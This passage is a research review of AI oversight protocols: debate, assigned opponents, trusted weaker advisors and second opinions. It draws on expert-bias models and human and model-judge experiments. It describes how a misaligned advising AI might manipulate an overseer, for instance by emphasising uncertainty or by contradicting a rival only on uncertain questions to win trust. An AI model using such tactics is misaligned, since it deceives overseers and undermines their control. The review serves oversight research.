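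The protocol suits a weak opponent unusually well. The opponent can be much less capable than the advising AI because it only has to pick among the papers in the right proportions, not identify which are wrong. Unfortunately, the protocol is a poor fit for many safety claims, because a single flaw can overturn them. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all of its thousand critical joints are sound. One bad joint then overturns the safety claim, so ρ is 1,000, and a random pick finds that joint one time in a thousand. If the rules capped ρ at 10, the AI would lose with this argument even if every joint were sound. It would need an argument that doesn't depend on every joint, such as evidence that the bridge has enough spare strength to survive a few bad ones.

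### When the judge makes mistakes

These results all assume that the judge decides the last step correctly. Cross-examination depends heavily on this, because the verdict depends on a single step that an advisor chooses. Suppose the engineer misjudges one step in a hundred. If nobody can predict her mistakes, she gets about 1% of debates wrong. If she always misjudges the same kind of step, a calculation of a million steps may contain 10,000 of them, and an opponent that knows her weakness can defeat a correct calculation every time by choosing one of them.

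Lechner and colleagues study AIs that learn from the verdicts of a judge whose errors can be arbitrary, including predictable ones. In each round the AIs answer a question, debate it and hear the verdict, but never learn the true answer. Lechner and colleagues construct problems on which the best learner makes *d* mistakes if the judge is perfect. If the judge gets *k* rounds wrong, every learner makes at least on the order of *d* times *k* mistakes. With *d* = 10 and *k* = 20, that is at least on the order of 200.

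In ordinary learning, a system whose feedback is wrong 2% of the time can eventually reduce its own error rate to about 2%, but in debate its error rate may never get close to that. Lechner and colleagues find problems that two cooperating AIs can learn after a fixed number of mistakes but two opposed AIs cannot learn. These results describe worst cases in training. An engineer's misjudgment of one bridge is a single mistake, but it can spread if developers then train the advising AI on her verdicts.

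*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* includes human error in its theory of a person checking a single AI. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If a check passes 30% of false claims and the person carries it out wrongly 10% of the time, a false claim gets through one round at most 40% of the time, and through five independent rounds at most about 1% of the time. But the rounds aren't independent if the person has misunderstood the check, because they will probably make the same mistake in all five.

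### Experts who want something

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) assumes that the listener can't check anything. Suppose the engineer has to choose a weight limit on a scale from 0 to 1, and the right limit is equally likely to be anywhere on it. Her loss is the square of the distance between her choice and the right limit. Two experts know the right limit, but each wants her to choose a figure that differs from it by a fixed amount, his bias. Everyone knows the biases. The experts speak in turn, and the second hears the first.

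Even a slightly biased expert can't pass on everything he knows, because he would exaggerate if the person he advises took his figures at face value. He can credibly tell her only roughly where the right limit lies. An expert from a haulage firm who wants the limit 1/40 too high can tell her which of four ranges the right limit falls in, while one who wants it 1/9 too high can tell her only which of two.

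| Whom the engineer hears | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.0833 |
| Haulage expert with bias 1/40 | 0.0083 |
| Haulage expert with bias 1/9 | 0.0332 |
| Both haulage experts, if she uses what both say | 0.0247 |
| An expert who wants a lower limit, then the haulage expert with bias 1/9 | 0.0009 |

Two experts biased in the same direction are no better for the decision maker than the less biased one alone. If neither expert knew about the other, hearing both would help her slightly, reducing her loss to 0.0081. When they do know about each other, the presence of the more biased expert makes the other's advice less precise, and she does best to ignore the more biased one.

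Opposed biases help because each expert can punish the other's lies. Suppose an expert for the residents, who wants a low limit, speaks first. The engineer follows him unless the haulage expert names a figure at least 2/9 higher, in which case she follows the haulage expert. If the right limit is 0.5, the haulage expert would like 0.61. When the residents' expert truthfully says 0.5, the haulage expert would have to name at least 0.72 to change the limit. That is as far from 0.61 as 0.5 is, so he agrees. If the residents' expert says 0.4, the haulage expert objects and gets 0.62. The residents' expert therefore does better by telling the truth. This works for any right limit below 7/9, above which a figure 2/9 higher would be off the scale.

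The engineer learns nothing from either expert if both are extremists, meaning that each has a bias of at least half the scale. If only one is an extremist, the order in which they speak can matter. In Krishna and Morgan's example, an extremist has a bias of −1/2 and a more moderate expert has a bias of 1/3. The engineer learns the right limit exactly over part of the scale if the extremist speaks first, but learns nothing if the extremist speaks second.

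An assigned opponent is an extremist because it argues for rejection whatever the truth is. If the advising AI wants approval just as unconditionally, the overseer can learn nothing from what either of them merely asserts. If the AI is only moderately biased, the model suggests that the opponent should speak first, whereas in a follow-up hearing it speaks second. These results concern claims that nobody can check, so they don't apply when the opponent can show the engineer evidence such as a cracked joint.

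In the 1999 model, each expert speaks once. Krishna and Morgan's 2001 version adds a rebuttal, which they show can lead experts with opposed biases to reveal everything. The 1999 paper also notes that two perfectly informed experts who speak simultaneously can reveal everything, but this result does not hold if their information contains any noise.

### A loyal advisor who knows less

Krishna and Morgan's experts are equally well informed, so their model can't describe a capability gap between advisors. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, study a leader who can consult a well-informed but biased expert, a loyal advisor who knows less, or both. The leader and the expert each see a yes-or-no signal about the right decision. The loyal advisor sees a similar signal, but it is sometimes reversed. Everyone knows how biased the advisors are.

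Adding a loyal advisor can make an honest expert dishonest. Suppose an expert wants a higher figure than the leader does and has seen a sign pointing to a low one. If he lies, the leader's decision moves up. If it moves by more than twice his bias, it overshoots what he wants by so much that he would have done better to tell the truth. With a second advisor, each report counts for less, so a lie moves the decision by a smaller amount, which may be just what the expert wants.

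When the loyal advisor's sign is reversed 20% of the time, his own bias is small and advice costs almost nothing, Migrow and colleagues' formulas give the leader an average loss of 0.056 without any advice.

| Expert's bias | Whom the leader should consult | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.117 | Both | 0.039 |
| Between 0.117 and 0.125 | The expert only | 0.042 |
| Above 0.125 | The loyal advisor only | 0.051 |

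As the expert's bias grows, the leader first drops the loyal advisor to keep the expert honest, then drops the expert and takes the loyal advisor back. In this example, she does better without the loyal advisor only over a narrow range of bias. The range can shrink further if the loyal advisor sometimes answers at random, but it doesn't disappear as long as advice costs something. A better-informed loyal advisor widens the range, because his reports lead her to give the expert's less weight. If he knows as much as the expert, the expert stays honest alongside him only up to a bias of 0.100.

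A weaker trusted model that knows very little would therefore have little effect on the advising AI's honesty, but it would also give the overseer little information. A more serious problem is that an AI determined to get its proposal approved has a bias far above 0.125. The overseer should then rely on the weaker model alone and accept worse decisions, losing the benefit of the more capable advisor.

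In both models, the harm depends on the advisors knowing about each other. An overseer could consult the trusted model without telling the advising AI, so that the AI has no reason to change what it says. This would be hard to keep secret, since if she often refused the AI's proposals for reasons it never mentioned, it could work out that she has another advisor.

### When both sides argue from the same evidence

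Sometimes the overseer already has all the evidence and needs help interpreting it. *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models this as a lawsuit over damages. The plaintiff and the defendant each propose a statistical explanation of the same evidence, and each explanation implies an award. The court wants to pick the explanation under which the evidence is more likely.

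If the court compares likelihoods perfectly, either side can beat an exaggerated account with a slightly more reasonable one, so both end up proposing the best reading of the evidence. If the court makes errors, a side can sometimes gain by exaggerating. In Froeb and colleagues' example, the evidence consists of two numbers, 0.2 and 0.5, and the best reading implies an award of 0.349. The defendant argues for 0.253 and the plaintiff for 0.507. The court sides with the plaintiff 43% of the time, so the average award is 0.362.

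The court is therefore biased towards the plaintiff, even though the evidence is less favourable to the plaintiff and the plaintiff's account is further from the best reading. The evidence lies towards the low end of the scale, so there is more room to exaggerate upwards, and doing so damages credibility less. The plaintiff also chooses an explanation in which numbers vary widely, which implies that two of them are weak evidence. An advising AI with a weak case might similarly emphasise uncertainty.

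The average error is small, but an overseer who decides once gets one of the two claims, and both are well away from the best reading. An overseer who couldn't compare the explanations at all would hear claims of 0 and 1. As she gets better at comparing them, or as evidence accumulates, both claims move towards the best reading and the bias disappears. So a weak overseer chooses badly between the explanations and also gives her advisors reason to offer worse ones.

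Both sides in this model are equally good at constructing explanations. An opponent that couldn't find a convincing alternative would put less pressure on the advising AI to be reasonable. By comparison, a neutral expert appointed by the court would report 0.349. A weaker trusted AI could fill that role if it could find the best reading.

### Competition among misaligned AIs

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask whether several AIs with different faults can serve a user as well as one AI that wants exactly what she wants. Their main condition is that a weighted sum of the AIs' goals, with no negative weights, comes close to the user's goals. (A constant added to the sum makes no difference.)

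One of their examples is a doctor who uses AIs sponsored by drug companies. Suppose two numbers describe each party's goals: the weight it puts on the patient's health and the weight it puts on sales of drug A. The doctor's goals are (1, 0). One AI, sponsored by the maker of drug A, has goals (1, 1). The other, sponsored by a competitor that loses whenever drug A sells, has goals (1, −1). Half of each gives

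½(1, 1) + ½(1, −1) = (1, 0)

so the condition holds, although neither AI shares the doctor's goals.

Now suppose the AIs have goals (1, 1) and (1, 2). With weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the sum is (*w*₁ + *w*₂, *w*₁ + 2*w*₂). The second number is zero only if both weights are zero, and then the first number is zero too. Both goals include selling drug A, so no mixture of them can represent a doctor who doesn't care about selling it. This resembles Krishna and Morgan's result that a second expert with a similar bias adds nothing.

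When the condition holds, competition works because at least one of the AIs also loses when the doctor does. If she does worse than she could with a perfectly aligned AI, the weighted sum of the AIs' payoffs is also lower than it could be. At least one of them would therefore gain by advising her as an aligned AI would, so the poor outcome isn't stable.

The same arithmetic applies to an assigned opponent. Each pair of numbers gives the weight on a good decision, then the weight on getting approval. The overseer's goals are (1, 0), and those of an opponent whose only goal is refusal are (0, −1). If the advising AI's goals are (1, 1), adding them to the opponent's gives (1, 0), which matches the overseer's. If the AI's only goal is approval, (0, 1), no mixture of its goals and the opponent's puts any weight on a good decision, as in the case of the two extremists.

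The theory assumes that the AIs all have the same information, that their developers commit in advance to how they will converse, and that the user knows these rules and responds to them in the best possible way. In a version of the result with weaker assumptions, the user tries out all the AIs, measures how well she does with each, and then uses only the best. That may suit a doctor with thousands of patients, but an overseer who has to approve a rare and irreversible action has no such trial period.

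Collina and colleagues also tested whether the condition is likely to hold. They used a language model prompt to represent a person's values, and 100 reworded versions of it to represent imperfectly aligned AIs. The model judged 1,000 ethical scenarios with each version. A weighted mixture of the versions' judgments matched the original prompt's much better than the best single version did, and survey data from real people gave similar results. This is evidence that a mixture can come close to a person's goals, but not that people make better decisions with competing AIs. A mixture also wouldn't help with a fault that all the AIs share.

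The follow-up paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), allows the AIs to know different things. An AI can't win a user over with information it doesn't have, so the guarantee shrinks to what the user could achieve with a perfectly aligned AI that knows only what all the competing AIs know. If a weaker trusted model is needed to balance the advising AI's goals, the overseer is guaranteed only advice as good as the weaker model's knowledge allows.

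The follow-up also considers many users with different goals. If each AI can treat every user separately, the guarantee holds for all of them under a fairly weak condition. But if it has to treat all users alike, there are stable outcomes in which the AIs reveal almost nothing, because information that would help one user could lead another to do something the AI's provider dislikes.

### Judging advice that nobody followed

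An overseer trying to learn from experience which advisor knows more sees only the results of what she did. If she follows the AI's advice to raise a bridge's weight limit and the bridge holds, she still doesn't know whether the opponent's proposal would have been better. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies this problem with a government whose choices have visible results and an opposition whose proposals nobody tries. One of them knows everything the other knows and more. An observer scores each round and uses the average score to decide which is better informed.

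If two parties choose at the same time, some scoring rule can identify the better-informed one in the long run. If one reacts to the other's choice, no scoring rule can do so in general. In a special case close to an overseer's work, each round brings a risky project to accept or reject, and rejecting it has a known result. A scoring rule can work here if the advisor speaks before the decision-maker chooses, but not if the decision-maker goes first. An alternative advisor should therefore record its recommendation before it hears the advising AI's proposal.

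A test that identifies the better-informed party can still lead to poor decisions. Babichenko assumes that both parties care only about passing the test, and a decision-maker who wants to look well informed may not make the best decisions. With two options, no scoring rule can both identify the better-informed party and guarantee more than half of the benefit of the best decisions, and choosing at random already achieves half. An overseer could avoid the problem by occasionally following the rejected advice to see what happens, which is reasonable for a maintenance schedule but not for a bridge's weight limit.

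## Experiments in which people hear two advisors

Experimenters can observe how a judge responds to competing advice, whereas modelers have to assume it. They usually ask people a question with a known answer and count how many get it right before and after hearing the advisors.

### Debate and consultancy with human judges

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments and analysed 507 people's judgments. Each participant saw two statements about a scientific or technological development, chose the one that seemed true and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One pair concerned American policy in the 1970s. Either the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market, or it had paid for research into them and concluded that they weren't viable. Participants then read a three-round debate between two copies of the same AI and chose again. In the consultancy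 experiment, they questioned a single AI instead.

Of the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, 38 (41.3%) were right before and 53 (57.6%) were right after. Nineteen moved from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. The improvement was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (p = .028). Consultancy, in which people hear only one advisor, brought no improvement. Of 80 people, 41 were right before it and 39 after, with 16 moving to the right answer and 18 away from it. Their confidence still rose by 16 points, compared with 10 points in the debate group.

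The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks because the judges started below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. About half of them held a false general belief, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and Carro and colleagues wrote the false statements to fit those beliefs. The debates corrected some false first impressions, but the judges may have ended up little better than chance, since their final accuracy of 57.6% among 92 people is compatible with a true figure from about 48% to 68%.

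In two of the other experiments, participants also read a debate first, then discussed the question in a group. Accuracy rose by 11 percentage points in one and by 4 in the other, but neither gain was statistically significant. Across all three experiments, 324 people read a debate and answered the same question again; 58 switched from a wrong answer to the right one and 25 did the reverse, a gain of about 10 percentage points. That is probably a better estimate than 16 percentage points, since all 324 had done the same thing up to that point.

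Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carries over to related questions. For example, after a debate about the 1970s policy, a participant might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the related one, with a p-value of 1.0, so the experiment gives no statistical evidence that these judges did better than chance. The claim rests on the similarity between 58.4% and the 57.6% accuracy of people who answered the same question twice. But the 95% interval for the difference between the two figures runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the benefit may have carried over completely or not at all.

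Voting produced the highest accuracy. Carro and colleagues took people who had read the same debate, sorted them after the fact into 72 groups of three, and counted each group's majority answer. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident votes, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains had a p-value of .028, but they come from answers in the same three experiments, so they aren't new evidence that debate works. They suggest that an organisation with several overseers should let each of them decide separately. When participants talked to one another after a debate, their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

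Few people have firm views about supersonic aircraft. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which many people do. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream scientific views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and asked them to judge claims such as that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. The advisors were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources, and the judges could question them. (For a second set of claims, about climate, only language models acted as judges.)

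In 448 debate sessions, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. In 448 consultancy sessions, it slipped from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate helped both groups of judges by about 7 points, but consultancy affected them differently:

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

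Rahman and colleagues report that mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, and sceptical judges were 4.7 points more accurate. About half of the 15.2-point difference arose because the consultant made mainstream judges less accurate, and the 4.7-point difference could easily be chance. The figures therefore don't show that debate works three times as well on people with mainstream views.

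Debate also left people with a more realistic idea of how much they knew. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome. Lower is better, and someone who always said 50% would get 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so those who heard a lone consultant would have scored better by always saying 50%. The 896 sessions came from only 68 people, who each judged several claims, so these results are less certain than if each session had involved a different person.

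According to Carro and colleagues, earlier experiments with human judges gave mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. Human judges also benefited substantially in a similar 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, adds that in a 2024 comparison of AI advisors of different strengths, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change a belief they already hold. If so, an alternative advisor with its own access to the sensor readings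 or maintenance records should help an overseer more than one that can only argue.

### When people keep their first answer

The published figures also make it possible to work out how informative it is when a judge hears the opposing argument and keeps their first answer. In the table, the debate figures for Carro and colleagues cover all 324 people. The bottom row covers the sessions in which Rahman and colleagues' consultant happened to argue against the judge's first answer.

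| What judges heard | Right answers given up | Wrong answers given up | Share wrong at first | Share wrong among answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (Carro and colleagues) | 16% | 35% | 52% | 45% |
| One consultant (Carro and colleagues) | 44% | 41% | 49% | 50% |
| Debate (Rahman and colleagues) | 15% | 45% | 37% | 27% |
| One consultant (Rahman and colleagues) | 31% | 46% | 39% | 33% |
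| One consultant who opposed the judge (Rahman and colleagues) | 51% | 75% | 37% | 23% |

In both sets of debates, people gave up wrong answers at least twice as often as right ones. Answers that people kept after a debate were therefore more likely to be right than untested ones, but only modestly. Among Carro and colleagues' participants, 45% of those who kept their answers were wrong.

The consultant in the bottom row was in much the same position as an assigned opponent who speaks alone. People who held out against it were wrong only 23% of the time, the lowest figure in the last column. But it talked judges out of 71 right answers and only 62 wrong ones, and accuracy in these sessions fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. A lone opponent may therefore be a good test of an approval but a bad way to reach a decision. An overseer who resists it has more reason to trust her approval, but one who gives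 in is about as likely to have dropped a good decision as a bad one. People who changed their minds after a debate ended up right more often, 63% of the time in Rahman and colleagues' experiment and 70% of the time in Carro and colleagues'.

These figures can't substitute for the survival rates of manipulated and free approvals. The judges' first answers were their own guesses, and no AI had spent even an hour persuading them. A belief that an AI has carefully built up could be much harder to change. Most of the wrong answers were also honest mistakes, and an opponent that exposes those well may be worse at exposing manipulation.

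### A second opinion beside the AI's recommendation

An overseer usually starts with one recommendation rather than two rival arguments. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) studied this situation in *Does More Advice Help?*. Online workers decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative while looking at an AI's answer, which was right for 15 of the reviews. Some of them also saw a second opinion on every review from another worker, who had judged it without knowing the AI's answer.

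Lu and colleagues measured over-reliance (accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong) and under-reliance (rejecting it when it is right). In their first experiment, with 428 people, second opinions from workers who usually agreed with the AI cut over-reliance by 12 percentage points but raised under-reliance by 6. Overall accuracy didn't change significantly.

The AI was wrong on a quarter of the reviews, so the drop in over-reliance raised people's accuracy by about 3 points (a quarter of 12). It was right on the other three quarters, so the rise in under-reliance lowered their accuracy by about 4.6 points (three quarters of 6.1). If both effects were the same size with other AIs, this second opinion would improve accuracy only if the AI was right less than about two thirds of the time. Few organisations would let such an AI advise them on anything important. An overseer might still accept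 the loss of accuracy if a wrong approval does far more harm than a wrong refusal, as it does when the proposal can't be undone.

Lu and colleagues meant to vary only how often the alternative advisor agreed with the AI, but this also varied the capability gap between the two. Judging by their figures, the workers who usually agreed with the AI were right about 72% of the time, nearly as often as the AI. The workers who usually disagreed with it were right only about 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing, yet they reduced people's reliance on the AI the most, both when it was wrong and when it was right. An incompetent advisor can evidently make people reject an AI's advice just by contradicting it often. An organisation that judged alternative advisors by how many approvals they overturned would therefore have chosen the least accurate ones in this experiment.

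People didn't rely on the AI more when the second opinion agreed with it. On reviews where the AI was wrong, they relied on it less than people without a second opinion did, even when the worker who gave the second opinion had made the same mistake. Lu and colleagues suggest that participants may have used the overall level of disagreement as a rough guide to the AI's accuracy, without judging who was right about each review. The second opinions were verdicts without reasons, so participants had little else to judge by.

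In a second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinions came from another worker and others that they came from another AI. The label made no significant difference to how people used the opinions. People in two of the four groups that received a second opinion were significantly less accurate than those who saw only the first AI's answer.

The last experiment, with 336 people, let participants ask for a second opinion. Only a little over a third did. Across all participants, having the option still raised under-reliance. Lu and colleagues then compared each person who had asked at least once with a similar person who had no such option. In the 31 pairs where the second opinions came from workers who usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance was 47% with the option and 61% without it, and under-reliance wasn't significantly higher. When the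 second opinions came from workers who usually disagreed with the AI, the option did raise under-reliance.

This is the paper's most hopeful result but also its weakest evidence. Lu and colleagues looked for it after seeing the data, the sample is tiny, and people who ask for a second opinion may differ from people who don't in ways that matching by age and education can't remove. It is also a poor guide to manipulation, because asking for help when something seems wrong protects people from an AI that makes visible mistakes, but an overseer who has been successfully manipulated won't want to ask.

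A second opinion that comes with reasons might make people think harder. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) proposes using language models as devil's advocates that challenge AI systems' explanations of their outputs. Users would have to defend a decision against objections before making it final, and the objections would start simple and become harder as people got used to them. According to the paper, users will probably resist somewhat, because they are used to chat assistants that help them and may feel interrogated. Overseers who find the objections tiresome might learn to give whatever answer ends the conversation soonest.

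### An advisor who contradicts to win trust

So far each decision has stood alone, but an overseer who works with the same two advisors for months will come to trust one more than the other. *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence* (Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues, 2021) studied how advisors can exploit this. In the game, a client bets on whether a lottery will come up black or white, and before each of 20 rounds she chooses which of two advisors to follow. Both advisors see the same evidence about the chance of black, and each recommends a colour with some degree of confidence. The client bets as her chosen advisor recommends, but she sees both recommendations and the result.

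Kurvers and colleagues assumed that clients trust an advisor more after a confident prediction that comes true. If *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the client's trust in the two advisors, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the probabilities that they gave to the colour that won, her new trust in the first advisor is

*w*₁*c*₁² / (*w*₁*c*₁² + *w*₂*c*₂²)

Suppose the client gives the chosen advisor 0.8 of her trust and the ignored one 0.2. If both report the evidence honestly, they say the same thing, and her trust in each stays the same however often they are right. The ignored advisor can gain trust only by disagreeing. Suppose the chosen advisor gives black a probability of 5/9 and the ignored one says white is certain. If white wins, *c*₁ is 4/9 and *c*₂ is 1, so trust in the chosen advisor falls from 0.8 to about 0.44 and the client switches. If black wins, the ignored advisor is wrong, but the client wasn't following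 it anyway. An advisor that wants influence should therefore be honest while the client follows it and contradict its rival while she doesn't.

Kurvers and colleagues tested a milder version of this strategy on 802 people in seven studies. One advisor, a programmed cartoon figure, always told the truth. The other told the truth when chosen, but when it was ignored and the evidence was weak, it recommended the opposite colour. People came to prefer this second advisor, although its advice was never more likely to be right than the honest advisor's. In a study of 160 people who each decided alone, the odds of choosing it grew by roughly 10% a round when the evidence was weakest and by about 3% when the evidence was strongest. In one study, with 45 participants, the preference was not statistically significant.

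Deciding in groups did not protect participants, as the strategic advisor also won over groups of five who voted anonymously and pairs who talked the choice over before each round. Participants were most likely to switch advisors when they had lost a bet and the advisor they'd ignored had recommended the other colour. But when the outcome is close to a coin toss, losing a bet is almost no evidence of who gives better advice.

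An assigned opponent has this advantage without scheming. It argues against every proposal, so whenever an approved proposal goes badly, the opponent will have objected in advance. An overseer who remembers those occasions better than the many times it objected to something harmless may come to trust it more than an honest advising AI. A misaligned AI serving as the alternative advisor could use the strategy on purpose, by contradicting its rival only on uncertain questions, where an error is hard to tell from bad luck. A full record of both advisors' predictions would help, but an overseer often can't see what would have happened if she had refused a proposal, whereas Kurvers and colleagues' participants could always see whether the ignored advice would have won.

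### Accuracy is not freedom

All of these experiments record whether people were right, how confident they were, or whose advice they followed. These measures don't show whether a choice was free, since a judge who is frightened into picking the true statement counts as a success. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on people who receive advice from several AIs, comes a little closer to measuring this by asking participants whether they felt pressure from the AI and whether it guided their opinion. Participants might report nagging when asked, but they can't report influence they don't notice.

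Most of the experiments also give the two advisors equal ability. Carro and colleagues had copies of one model debate each other, as did Rahman and colleagues, and Kurvers and colleagues showed both advisors the same evidence. Lu and colleagues' second opinions did vary in quality, but they were one-word verdicts, and the AI they accompanied wasn't trying to persuade anyone. Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment, in which a weaker model warned people about an AI that might have a hidden goal, comes closest to the situation of an overseer with a weaker trusted model. To learn how quickly the check fails as the capability gap grows, experimenters would have to keep the advising AI the same and pair it with weaker and weaker opponents for different groups of people.

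## Experiments with unequal models as judges and opponents

Researchers can run thousands of debates between language models, with another model as judge, so they can vary each party's ability much more freely than in experiments with people. But they usually have one model play both advisors and a weaker model act as judge, so most of their evidence is about the capability gap between advisors and judge. It is only indirect evidence about how well an opponent weaker than the advising AI would work.

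### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had one model play two roles. As the proposer, it solved a problem and argued for its answer. As the critic, it read that answer, said whether it agreed and gave its reasons. Unlike an assigned opponent, the critic was free to agree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The judge saw the whole problem, so the critic had no hidden facts to reveal. For example, the critic might name an input that makes the proposer's program fail, and the judge could work through the program with that input.

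The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. For comparison, the proposer argued to the same judges without a critic, which is a form of consultancy.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for approving everything. If 75 of 100 answers are right, a judge that approves all of them is 75% accurate but useless as a check. Each verdict has an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often the verdict is right when the judge gives it with the share of answers deserving that verdict that receive it. This judge's F1 score is about 0.86 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is about 0.43. In the table, a gain of one point is a rise of 0.01.

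| Arguing model and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain from critic | Judge checks for itself, without and with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
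| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

The critic clearly helped in the top three pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. The gap in ability between debater and judge doesn't explain this. Gemini 3 Flash benefited even though it could solve only one puzzle in eight by itself. gpt-oss-20B gained nothing, although it was nearly as good at the task as the model it judged.

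Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped when two conditions were met. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objections rather than summarise them as testimony. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score came within 3 points of the critic's. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, so the judge had nothing to gain by listening. All the models, including those in the failed pairings, were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that ability alone doesn't make a critic helpful.

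The last column of the table shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict. With a critic present, gpt-oss-20B did so in 31% of the cases that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, compared with 82% without one. Its score hardly changed, because the critic it now relied on was about as good as the judge. An overseer who reacted this way would make equally good decisions, but she would depend on the critic instead of the advising AI and would still not be making the decisions herself.

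In the successful pairings, the critic helped mainly by making judges less likely to endorse wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues report that the rate of these endorsements fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while judges rejected right answers about as often as before. These points are probably a share of all answers, since a fall of that size among wrong answers alone would be too small to produce such large gains in macro-F1. In a separate comparison, when the larger Qwen judge saw the critic's opening statement as well as the bare answer, its approval of wrong answers fell by 35 points and its approval of right ones rose by about 2.

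The same comparison was less reassuring for Claude Opus 4.5, which tended to reject puzzle answers it couldn't work out itself. The critic's opening statement raised the model's approval of right answers by 33 points, but also raised its approval of wrong ones by 8.5. A critic that is free to agree can make an overseer more likely to approve a bad proposal. An assigned opponent can't mislead her this way because it never endorses a proposal.

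With only five pairings, the explanation is still a hypothesis, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Neither condition held in either unsuccessful pairing, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The unsuccessful pairings also used less capable models. The results from those pairings rule out gains of more than about 3 to 5 points, but not smaller ones. The size of the benefit also depends on the judge's instructions. Simpler instructions halved the gain in the larger Qwen pairing to 7.3 points, because the judge became better at assessing a proposer arguing alone.

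### Stronger and weaker judges

Elasky and colleagues tested how much the judge's ability matters by having the larger model also judge the debates from the larger Qwen pairing. Without a critic, the score rose from 0.69 to 0.81. With a critic, it rose only from 0.83 to 0.84. The critic's contribution shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, and with the simpler instructions it was indistinguishable from zero. The smaller judge with a critic did slightly better than the larger judge without one. A critic adds little when an overseer can already assess a proposal well, but may add a lot when she can't, provided she can follow the critic's objections.

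A judge can also be too weak to follow a debate. Carro and colleagues found that human judges became more accurate after reading debates. They gave the same kind of debates to several language models, which also answered before and after reading.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
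| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

GPT-5.2's gain was statistically significant (p = .044), and Claude Sonnet 4's loss narrowly missed significance (p = .068). Each change amounts to about a dozen answers out of nearly 200, so neither is strong evidence about that model. The evidence for Gemma's loss is much stronger. Gemma, a small model, answered nearly three quarters of the questions correctly on its own but only about half after reading both sides, which is no better than guessing. Two other small models also became less accurate, but not significantly.

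Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters, but not much weaker. They note that a 2024 experiment found a similar pattern when judges could see all the evidence. The human judges don't fit this pattern easily, because they benefited from debate even though the gap between them and the debaters was presumably the largest of all. The small models may have done badly for some other reason, such as having little practice at judging arguments. Increasing the number of models on a panel from three to seven did not significantly improve accuracy.

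### Estimating how oversight weakens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this decline with Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict who will win. Only the difference between two ratings matters. In their debate game, if the debaters have rating *D* and the judge has rating *J*, the chance that the judge picks the right answer is

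1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *J*)/400))

With equal ratings the chance is 50%. If the debaters are 400 points ahead, it is one in eleven, or about 9%.

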